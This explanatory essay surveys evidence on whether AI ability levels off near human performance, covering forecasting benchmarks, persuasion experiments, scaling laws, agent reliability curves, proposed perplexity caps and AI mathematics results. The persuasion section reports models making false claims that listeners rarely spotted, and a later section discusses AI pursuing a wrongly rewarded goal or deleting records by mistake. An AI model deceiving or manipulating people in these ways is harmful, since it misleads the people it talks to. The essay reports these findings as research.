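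On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced a more serious result. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had independently discovered weaknesses in part of the cryptography that internet security depends on. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies had already told the US government, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected systems and are withholding their methods.

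The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to them by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to speed up the same change three days before the announcement. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also backed a faster switch.

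Outsiders cannot yet judge how large the weaknesses are. The word "weakness" could describe an attack that is still impractical or one that breaks a code in about a second. Suppose an attack reduces the work of breaking a code from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰. The attack makes breaking the code about 270 million times faster, but a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. If the attack reduced the work to 2⁶⁰ steps, the same computer would need about a second.

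Still, the announcement is good evidence that human failure to solve a problem can be a poor guide to where the ceiling is. Experts had intensively studied the cryptography that protects the internet, and AI systems found flaws they had missed. The findings don't contradict any theorem or show that P equals NP. The replacement standards also rest on conjectures, though different ones. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already switching to new cryptographic systems. He made an exception for the possibility that AI would undermine all the hard problems cryptography relies on.

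Encryption would not necessarily stop a superintelligence from reading a message either, even if it could not break the mathematics. Gwern points out that the National Security Agency has often got round strong encryption without solving the underlying mathematical problem, by tampering with computers in the post, stealing keys and exploiting bugs in software. A superintelligence could try all of these, or wait until somebody decrypted the message.

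## Whether forecasting and persuasion have a ceiling near human level

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Nobody can calculate a ceiling for either task the way Turing proved a limit for the halting problem. Researchers can only measure how well people and AI perform and watch whether the scores stop improving. By December 2026, AI had roughly matched the best human forecasters and had surpassed expert persuaders in text conversations.

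### How forecasters keep score

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 80 per cent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. But *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that a low score does not prove much skill by itself. If only 5 per cent of the events in a set happen, a person who answers "5 per cent" every time scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about any particular event.

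A formula that Murphy published in 1973 separates the difficulty of the questions from the skill of the forecaster:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

Suppose 40 per cent of the events in a set happen. The uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is the score for saying 40 per cent every time. A better forecaster sorts the events into two equal groups, one where 10 per cent happen and one where 70 per cent do. This sorting, called resolution, lowers the score by 0.09 to 0.15. If the forecaster exaggerates and says 0 and 80 per cent instead, the calibration error adds 0.01.

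A forecaster can remove calibration error with practice, and the uncertainty term in a forecasting score depends only on the choice of questions. The ceiling on forecasting is therefore a limit on resolution, which is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Nobody knows how much resolution the available information allows.

### The race with the superforecasters

The main public comparison of human and AI forecasters began with *ForecastBench* (2024), a test that regularly generates 1,000 questions about the future, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 of the questions, and the superforecasters clearly beat the best model. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports scores of 0.096 for the superforecasters, 0.121 for the public and 0.122 to 0.136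 for the leading models, where lower is better.

The models then improved steadily. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an update from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported that they had passed the public and were gaining about 0.016 a year. In spring 2026 the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the remaining gap at 0.017 and projected parity for November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

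AI seems to have reached parity a few months early. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were each statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

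The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in July 2024, and the new systems answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI is being compared with a snapshot of human performance. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has a commercial interest in this objection, but the institute also says that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, forecasters add that many questions concern weather, sport and finance, where access to data helps more than judgement. They also point out that if enough systems enter, one will eventually pass the human score by luck.

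The market questions have another weakness, because entrants can see the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, calculated how much this helps. On the benchmark's scale, always forecasting 50 per cent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, so both seem to have added information beyond the price, but most entrants would have scored higher by copying it.

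A contest between people and machines on the same questions avoids both problems. The forecasting platform Metaculus pits a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best AI systems, or bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead fell to 0.26 that summer, a gap that chance could easily produce. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

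Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) also reported in September that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Winning one season takes some luck, but the bots were strong as a group. de Neufville counted five of them in the top ten that August in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and has since worked with a company that makes forecasting bots.

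### Telling a floor from a pause

AI could match the best human forecasters and persuaders whether the limit is near human level or far above it. To tell which is true, researchers need to see how far AI scores rise above those of the best people before they flatten.

Forecasting gains must level off at some point, because a forecaster who started at 0.08 and improved by 0.016 a year would have a perfect score in five years, which would require knowing the future. The bots gained only one point on the professionals between spring and summer 2026, after gaining almost 19 in the year before. A ceiling would produce a slowdown like this, but two close seasons are too few to distinguish a ceiling from ordinary noise.

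Small gains beyond human level will also be hard to detect. Suppose a new system is better than the superforecasters by 0.01, and the difference between their scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.1. A test would need nearly 800 shared questions to have a good chance of detecting the gain. The superforecasters' record includes only 57 resolved market questions. Dominus notes that about half of the benchmark's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100. If an event has a true chance of 3 per cent and the price matches it, copying the price scores 0.029 on average, so perfect foresight could improve the average score by only 0.029. A test full of such questions would show a low ceiling whether or not forecasts of wars and elections have one.

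Averaging forecasts helps only when the forecasters disagree. If two forecasters say 60 and 80 per cent, their average, 70 per cent, scores 0.01 better than the average of their two scores, whatever the outcome. In general, the gain equals the variance of the forecasts.

In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models predicted 104 football matches, and averaging their forecasts improved the score by only 0.0047, which means their probabilities were typically about four percentage points from the average. The best model scored 0.497 when it had outside information two hours before kick-off, compared with 0.498 for the bookmakers' odds. These scores add up the errors for a win, a draw and a loss, so they are higher than the ones above. Bookmakers with money at stake and models from several companies all reached nearly the same result, which is what one would expect near a floor on forecasting error.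 However, the models learned from similar text, and any that had read the odds would tend to agree with the bookmakers.

Forecasters can also agree and be wrong together. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. For example, in summer 2026 they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous problems in mathematics, that year. One such miss is weak evidence of bias, because one in twenty events with a 5 per cent chance should happen. But forecasters who repeatedly miss in the same direction could notice the pattern and correct for it. If Alexander is right about the pattern, the best human and AI forecasters had not reached the limit of accuracy on this subject, though some experts he mentions doubt that there is a problem.

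Alexander also describes an experiment that could measure a floor on forecasting error directly. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can save a game and replay it from the same point many times. If war breaks out in 700 of 1,000 replays, the chance of war from that position is about 70 per cent. No forecaster who sees only that position can expect to score better than 0.21, and any error above that is due to the forecaster. The result would not carry over directly to events such as elections, which nobody can replay, but it would show whether AI forecasters stop improving when they reach a known limit or well before it.

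Forecasting methods can still improve. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites an estimate that specialised forecasting tools improve forecasts as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Combining more bots does not necessarily improve a forecast, though. The average forecast of all 274 bots on Metaculus trailed the professionals by about 12 points because the weak bots dragged it down.

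The forecasting prediction has held so far. AI has matched trained people but has not clearly outperformed them, and a team of professionals was still slightly ahead in the latest results. But the prediction has not yet had a hard test, because AI only caught up in 2026. It will have failed if AI pulls well ahead of such teams on political questions over the next few seasons.

Even if forecasting has a ceiling near human level, AI could still change it a great deal. Hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI can answer in minutes. Someone planning for ten events that may or may not happen faces 1,024 combinations. No human team would forecast them all, but an AI could, given enough computing power. But its answers might not be good. In tests about a year ago, AI did significantly worse when asked how one event would change the chance of another, and experts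 told Alexander that top superforecasters were probably still better at this.

### AI against trained persuaders

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political party, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in about 64 per cent of the debates that had a winner. Without those facts, its advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. The human debaters were ordinary participants, so the result does not show how AI would fare against experts.

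Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study that included expert persuaders, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. Each person rated a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI who argued for it, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included world champion debaters and professional canvassers, and the best performers won up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about something else.

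| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Knew the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

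The coaching tool let debaters argue with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. The coached debaters wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their improvement was not statistically significant. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI average. The last lead in the table is relative to the AI in the coached debaters' own study.

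The AI lost its entire lead when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write short messages at human speed. It normally produced 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The slowed AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with how far opinions moved.

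This supports half of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, because the AI had no advantage over trained people at persuasion once it lost its speed. But they also thought that speed mattered in few tasks outside games such as chess, and it has turned out to matter in persuasion by text, where nobody using AI would slow it down for fairness.

### Size, speed and facts

Larger models are somewhat more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Returns to computing power therefore diminish sharply, but the gains had not levelled off, as they would at a ceiling.

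Other changes mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o with the same size but different later training differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Telling models to use facts and evidence raised their effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average, much less than Salvi's debates might have suggested.

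An earlier experiment found something close to a ceiling. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) compared 720 messages by 24 models in a survey of 25,982 people. The biggest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Once a model could write coherently and stay on topic, extra size made no clear difference. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a single message from the same model, so the earlier limit was on what one short message can do.

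Persuasion in conversation probably has a limit too, because the listener has limited time to read. Six replies of 294 words take about seven minutes at 250 words a minute. If an AI tripled the number of claims again to gain more influence, they would take over 20 minutes to read. The AI might also run short of good facts. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests this as one reason the most persuasive models in the 2025 experiments also made more false claims. Falsehoods did not seem to make the models more persuasive by themselves, but listeners were bad at spotting them.

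The importance of facts to persuasion is disputed. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. Prompting the models to use facts made Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect nearly in half. GPT-5 was most persuasive when simply told to persuade, and under that instruction it often urged people to take some action, such as signing a petition.

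Chen and colleagues also compared AI with campaign advertisements. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper college tuition, a chat with an AI raised support by 20 percentage points, and a video by a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The video lasted a minute at most and the people in it could not answer objections, so the result does not show that AI argues better than they do. The comparison is still useful to a campaign deciding how to spend its money.

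### How long it lasts, and what the laboratory leaves out

Most of AI's persuasive effect fades within weeks or months. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third remained after some weeks in experiments by Lin and colleagues. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. An AI might have to keep talking to people to have a lasting influence, but nobody has shown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or wear off.

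The people in these studies had agreed to take part and were paid for their time. The AI conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and unpaid people might not discuss policy with a stranger for that long. Voters also hear from friends, newspapers and the other side, whose campaign may have an equally persuasive AI. The human persuaders in these studies were all strangers to the people they tried to persuade. A doctor whom a patient has trusted for 20 years might do much better than a champion debater, and so might a salesperson who meets the customer face to face.

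The prediction was about people acting against their own interests, and there is little evidence on that. The closest test is the last experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers with professional fundraising experience increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. Giving up part of £1 is a small sacrifice, and many people already support the cause. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on the amount donated.

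So the broader idea behind the prediction, that trained people are already about as persuasive as anyone could be, has proved false for text conversations between strangers. The prediction itself is still untested. An experiment that tried to persuade people to hand over their savings would be unethical, so the first good evidence may come from fraud cases, even though victims in those cases aren't randomly assigned to a human or an AI.

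## What learning curves say about the errors that remain

Two seasons of forecasting contests are too few to show whether AI is near a limit. Researchers have a much longer record of how well language models predict text, the task they first train on. In that record, prediction error follows a simple formula that includes a minimum below which the error does not fall.

### The floor in the scaling laws

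A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Its loss on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives the right token a probability of 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69 on it, and one that gives it 1 per cent has a loss of 4.6. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, note that the average loss generally falls as a power of the model's size, the amount of training data or the computing power. Researchers call these regularities "scaling laws". With a floor included, the law for computing power is

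*L* = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*).

*L* is the average loss, and *C* is the computing power used for training. *E* is the floor, the loss that would remain however large *C* became. The rest of the loss falls as *C* grows. *A* sets the size of this part, and the exponent *α* sets how quickly it falls.

The floor exists because nobody can fully predict what people will write. Given only the words "my sister's name is", a perfect predictor could only give each name a probability that matched how common it was.

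To halve the reducible part, computing power must grow by a factor *k* for which *k*^(−*α*) = ½, so *k* = 2^(1/*α*). With an exponent of 0.05, *k* is 2²⁰, or about a million. A second halving takes another millionfold increase, so cutting the reducible part to a quarter takes about a trillion times the original computing power. A tenfold increase in computing power removes about 11 per cent of the reducible part.

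The exponent of 0.05 comes from a 2020 study led by the physicist Jared Kaplan, which used a formula with no floor. In 2022 a DeepMind team included a floor, and its results imply an exponent of about 0.15. At that rate, halving the reducible part takes only about 90 times the computing power. The floor explains part of the difference, because a curve flattening towards a floor looks like very slow progress to someone who assumes it is heading for zero.

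Nobody has observed a model at the floor, so the floor's height is an extrapolation. The DeepMind team put it at 1.69 for their text, and a later analysis of the same results put it at 1.82. Some of what looks random may be the result of computation that today's models cannot do. If a document gives a very large number followed by its prime factors, the factors look random to any predictor that can't work them out. A better learning method might therefore go below a floor fitted to current models.

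### How a small fall in loss can bring a large gain

A small fall in average loss can matter a great deal, because the average includes many easy tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether a mathematical argument works, and a better model picks the right one half the time instead of once in a hundred attempts. This lowers the average loss by only ln(50) / 1,000, or about 0.004.

Small improvements in loss also multiply over a long passage. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own measurements, which Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* as a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a more recent model. If these are natural logarithms per token, the recent model typically gives a passage of 100 tokens about three million times the probability that GPT-4 gives it (e¹⁵). Pachocki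 writes that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to appear below 0.8.

The floor determines how close this brings AI to the end of the curve. If the floor for OpenAI's text is 0.3, the reducible part of the loss fell from 0.61 to 0.46 between GPT-4 and the recent model, a drop of a quarter. If the floor is 0.7, the reducible part fell from 0.21 to 0.06, leaving little to gain from predicting text better.

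### Does intelligence grow with the logarithm of computing power?

An argument on LessWrong starts from the S-shaped curve that AI systems trace on almost any test, with success rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Effective computing power, which allows for better software, has grown roughly tenfold a year. The curve therefore keeps its shape when the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of computing power instead of the date:

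*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(log₁₀ *C* − *d*))).

*P* is the chance of success, *d* is the difficulty of the task, and *s* is the steepness of the curve. AI scores on a test typically rise from 10 to 90 per cent with about a tenfold increase in computing power, which makes *s* about 4.4. An AI that succeeds at a task half the time would succeed 1.2 per cent of the time at a task one unit harder, and about once in 6,600 attempts at a task two units harder. The formula sets no limit on *d*, so it is a mathematical version of the claim that there is always a harder problem to fail at.

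The same formula describes how people do on IQ tests, with IQ in place of the logarithm of computing power. The chance of answering a given question correctly typically rises from 10 to 90 per cent over about 50 IQ points. If the two curves measure the same thing, a tenfold increase in computing power corresponds to about 50 points, though the argument's range is 25 to 100. Going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would then take 18 tenfold increases. According to the argument, physics probably rules this out, since better chips and better algorithms might supply about five increases each. Forethought's rough estimate, discussed earlier, was 23 with the energy available on Earth, mostly because it included 12 from software. The supposed ceiling therefore depends largely on a guess about how much algorithms will improve.

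One reader objected that people design tests to be hard for current systems and to last a while, so the curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving. The link to IQ is weaker still. Human brains differ far too little in size and energy use for 50 points to reflect a tenfold difference in raw computing power. IQ is also defined by comparison with other people, with 15 points per standard deviation. The smartest of eight billion people should score just under 200, so an IQ of 1,000 has no agreed meaning.

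The idea that each tenfold increase brings a similar gain doesn't need IQ, however. Rearranging the scaling law gives

−ln(*L* − *E*) = *α* ln *C* − ln *A*.

Whether ability approaches a ceiling in these models depends on how it is defined. The quantity on the left rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in computing power, without limit, while ability defined as low loss approaches a ceiling.

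### Small errors over many steps

An AI that gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete all 100 steps correctly 99 per cent of the time, it would need to get each one right 99.99 per cent of the time, which means making a hundredth as many errors.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR had given AI agents 170 tasks, mostly involving software, and measured how long skilled people took to do them. An agent's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent. Ord found that a constant risk of failure for each minute of human working time explained the results about as well as METR's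 own curve. The chance of success is then

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the agent's half-life, which is also its 50 per cent horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of finishing Monday's work would have a 25 per cent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Setting *S*(*t*) equal to *p* and solving for *t* gives the horizon for any other success rate *p*: *t* = *h* × ln *p* / ln ½. The 99 per cent horizon is therefore about one sixty-ninth of the half-life (0.01005 / 0.693). METR's best agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes, so its 99 per cent horizon would have been about 51 seconds. If horizons double every seven months, the 99 per cent horizon would take about six doublings, or three and a half years, to reach 59 minutes.

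The constant-risk model predicted that Claude would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15 minutes. The model fitted people badly. They succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20 per cent of the time at 12-hour tasks, where a constant risk of failure implies 0.4 per cent. (Ord's essay gives 6.25 per cent because it halves the success rate each time the task doubles in length, instead of every hour and a half.) One explanation is that people notice and correct their earlier mistakes.

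### What later data did to the half-life

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, which allows the risk of failure to change as a task goes on:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*κ*).

The scale *λ* reflects how long the agent generally lasts before failing. The risk of failure is constant if the shape *κ* is 1 and falls with time if *κ* is below 1. Hamilton found *κ* values of about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading AI systems and 0.37 for people. Better models had lower risks overall but showed no clear improvement in *κ*. Ord accepted the result and, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the claim of a constant half-life.

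However, METR's original curve, a log-logistic, fits the data about as well as the Weibull does. The table shows what the three curves imply for an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of one hour, using a typical shape for each of the last two.

| Curve | 80 per cent horizon | 99 per cent horizon | Success at an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 0.4 per cent |
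| Weibull, *κ* = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 9 per cent |
| Log-logistic, slope 1 | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 11 per cent |

The curves are similar near the middle, where most of the data are, but diverge widely at very high reliability. METR said in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that it could not confidently measure horizons at success rates such as 95 per cent. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates around one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 tasks. So nobody knows how long a task today's agents could do as reliably as a bank or hospital would require.

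Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that even a perfectly measured curve of this kind could not prove that the risk falls during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The agent then succeeds at 45 per cent of one-hour tasks. If every task carried the same constant risk, it would succeed at only 4 per cent of four-hour tasks. With this mix it succeeds at 25 per cent, nearly all of them easy. The average risk therefore appears to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within every task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

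Zhao also tested whether a step becomes harder when it is part of a longer task. Qwen3-8B, an open model, did chains of simple arithmetic in which each result fed into the next. It got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but when the same 24 steps began a 48-step chain, it got them all right in only 573. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop between chains of 48 and 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the instructions accounted for much of the effect, and about half of it in gpt-oss-20b. When Zhao gave Qwen the correct result of step 24 and asked for the rest as a new task, its error rate returned to about the level for a short task.

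Treating a two-hour task as two one-hour tasks can be wrong, at least for arithmetic. Zhao reanalysed METR's data using repeated runs and found no evidence that the risk of failure falls during a task. For several leading models, the risk seemed to rise, but in the newer of METR's two data sets this rise disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also found that the risk grew with each step, and recommends planning for less reliability than a constant risk would suggest.

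All these curves describe how often agents finish without help. If a person or another program can check and correct the work halfway, errors don't have to accumulate across the whole task. Such checking is much easier for arithmetic than for a business plan.

### Scattered errors and systematic ones

Two AI systems with the same error rate can fail in different ways. Suppose each answers 90 per cent of exam questions correctly. One gives the same wrong answers to the same tenth of the questions every time. The other has a one-in-ten chance of getting any question wrong each time it is asked, so asking again helps only with this second system.

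Hägele and colleagues measured this difference by splitting error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the AI's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The team calls the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". In the exam example, it is zero for the first AI and, if error is measured by squared differences, at least 90 per cent for the second.

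The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about how an AI would behave in situations relevant to safety. The team also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

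On all these tasks, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This also held within single questions, where a model's longer answers were more incoherent than its shorter ones but about as accurate. The fact that harder questions usually require more reasoning therefore doesn't fully explain the pattern.

The effect of model size was less consistent. Larger Qwen models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions but stayed as scattered or became more scattered on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues call that last trend noisy. In the imitation task, larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

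The incoherent share of a model's error can rise even as the amount of incoherent error falls. If total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and the part due to variance falls from 0.20 to 0.08, the incoherent share rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

Variance is also easier to remove than bias. When the team averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. With a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.08, averaging eight answers would reduce the total error from 0.10 to 0.03, but more answers could never bring it below 0.02. The scaling law has the same form, a fixed floor plus a part that shrinks. But averaging cannot correct an action an AI has already taken, such as deleting a company's records or sending money to the wrong account.

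Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails on complex tasks, the failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would support juggins's worry about an AI that causes harm by mistake. But the tasks had clear targets, and the team believed that training had not meaningfully rewarded the wrong thing. They warn that if training did reward the wrong thing, systematic error could dominate as models improved, because a more capable AI would pursue the wrong target more accurately. The experiments on model size also used mostly small models, so they provide little direct evidence about a superintelligence.

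### One record on two scales

The scaling law can describe either endless growth or an approach to a ceiling, so a claim about where AI is heading depends on the measure used. Ord showed this with chess ratings, as described earlier, and makes a similar point about time horizons. Suppose an AI's success rate on one-hour tasks rises by five percentage points a year, and its risk of failure stays constant throughout each task.

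| Year | Success at one-hour tasks | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 per cent | 3.1 hours |
| 2 | 85 per cent | 4.3 hours |
| 3 | 90 per cent | 6.6 hours |
| 4 | 95 per cent | 13.5 hours |
| 5 | 100 per cent | Infinite |

The middle column shows steady progress that ends when no errors remain, although the last column on its own looks like an explosion. Ord compares this apparent explosion to the infinity at the edge of a black hole in the first mathematical description of one. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from the choice of coordinates.

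METR could not measure an infinite horizon, because its longest tasks take people about 16 hours. Even if it could, the result would show only that the AI never failed at the kinds of task in the test, however long they were. The AI might still be poor at learning from a few examples or coming up with original ideas. Another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind with far less computing power.

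Which scale to use depends on what someone needs from the AI. A company that runs a million jobs a year cares about the number of failures, while a mathematician may care only whether the AI can solve one particular problem.

### A cap on perplexity

The choice of measure became a practical matter in autumn 2026, when people at the leading AI companies began to discuss limits on how intelligent AI should become. Newton heard several speakers raise the idea at a Berkeley conference that October, and pointed out in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (2026) that much depends on how one defines and assesses intelligence.

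Pachocki proposed an answer the following month. Companies would agree on common limits, based partly on perplexity, and each would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Perplexity is e^*L*, where *L* is the average loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, so the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Altman and Brockman's proposal for shared limits followed about a week later. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, it would require safeguards before each step up.

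Pachocki argues that perplexity has remained a reliable guide to raw ability, while benchmarks have gone out of date within months. Perplexity also captures improvements in software, which a limit on computing power would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers it much better than computing power alone for this reason. Mowshowitz himself thinks it is a good candidate for one of several measures.

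Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But he argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete system of limits would need to make up for them. He also stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

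Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems and receives rewards for succeeding. Two companies could start with models that had the same loss, but if one then spent ten times as much on practice, it could end up with a model that was far better at programming. A company near the limit would have a strong reason to spend more on practice. It could also leave some kinds of text out of the first stage and teach them later, which would keep the measured loss above the limit without making the finished model less capable.

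If the floor were 0.6 on OpenAI's scale, multiplying computing power by any given amount would lower the loss less than half as much starting from 0.76 as starting from GPT-3.5's 0.99. Limits at 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65 would look evenly spaced, but the reducible loss would fall by a third between the first two and by half between the last two. At an exponent of 0.05, the first step would take about 3,300 times as much computing power and the second about a million times as much. The loss curve doesn't show whether the second step would also bring a much larger gain in ability.

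## How AI has done on hard tasks up to December 2026

Results on hard tasks are more direct evidence of AI's abilities than a loss curve, which does not show which tasks an AI can do. In 2026, people gave AI some very hard tasks. AI companies publicise successes more readily than failures, so the most informative results include the number of tasks attempted.

### Nine per cent of 4,000 problems

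After the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, that a gold medal there was a good guide to what AI could do. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open research problems. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9 per cent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6 per cent of the problems tried.

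Few of the published results have turned out to be wrong. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day and revised 14 more (Grossman 2026, *Mathslopapocalypse*). Leech and colleagues say such repairs are normal in advanced mathematics. They also report that 42 per cent of the results came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A person still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem.

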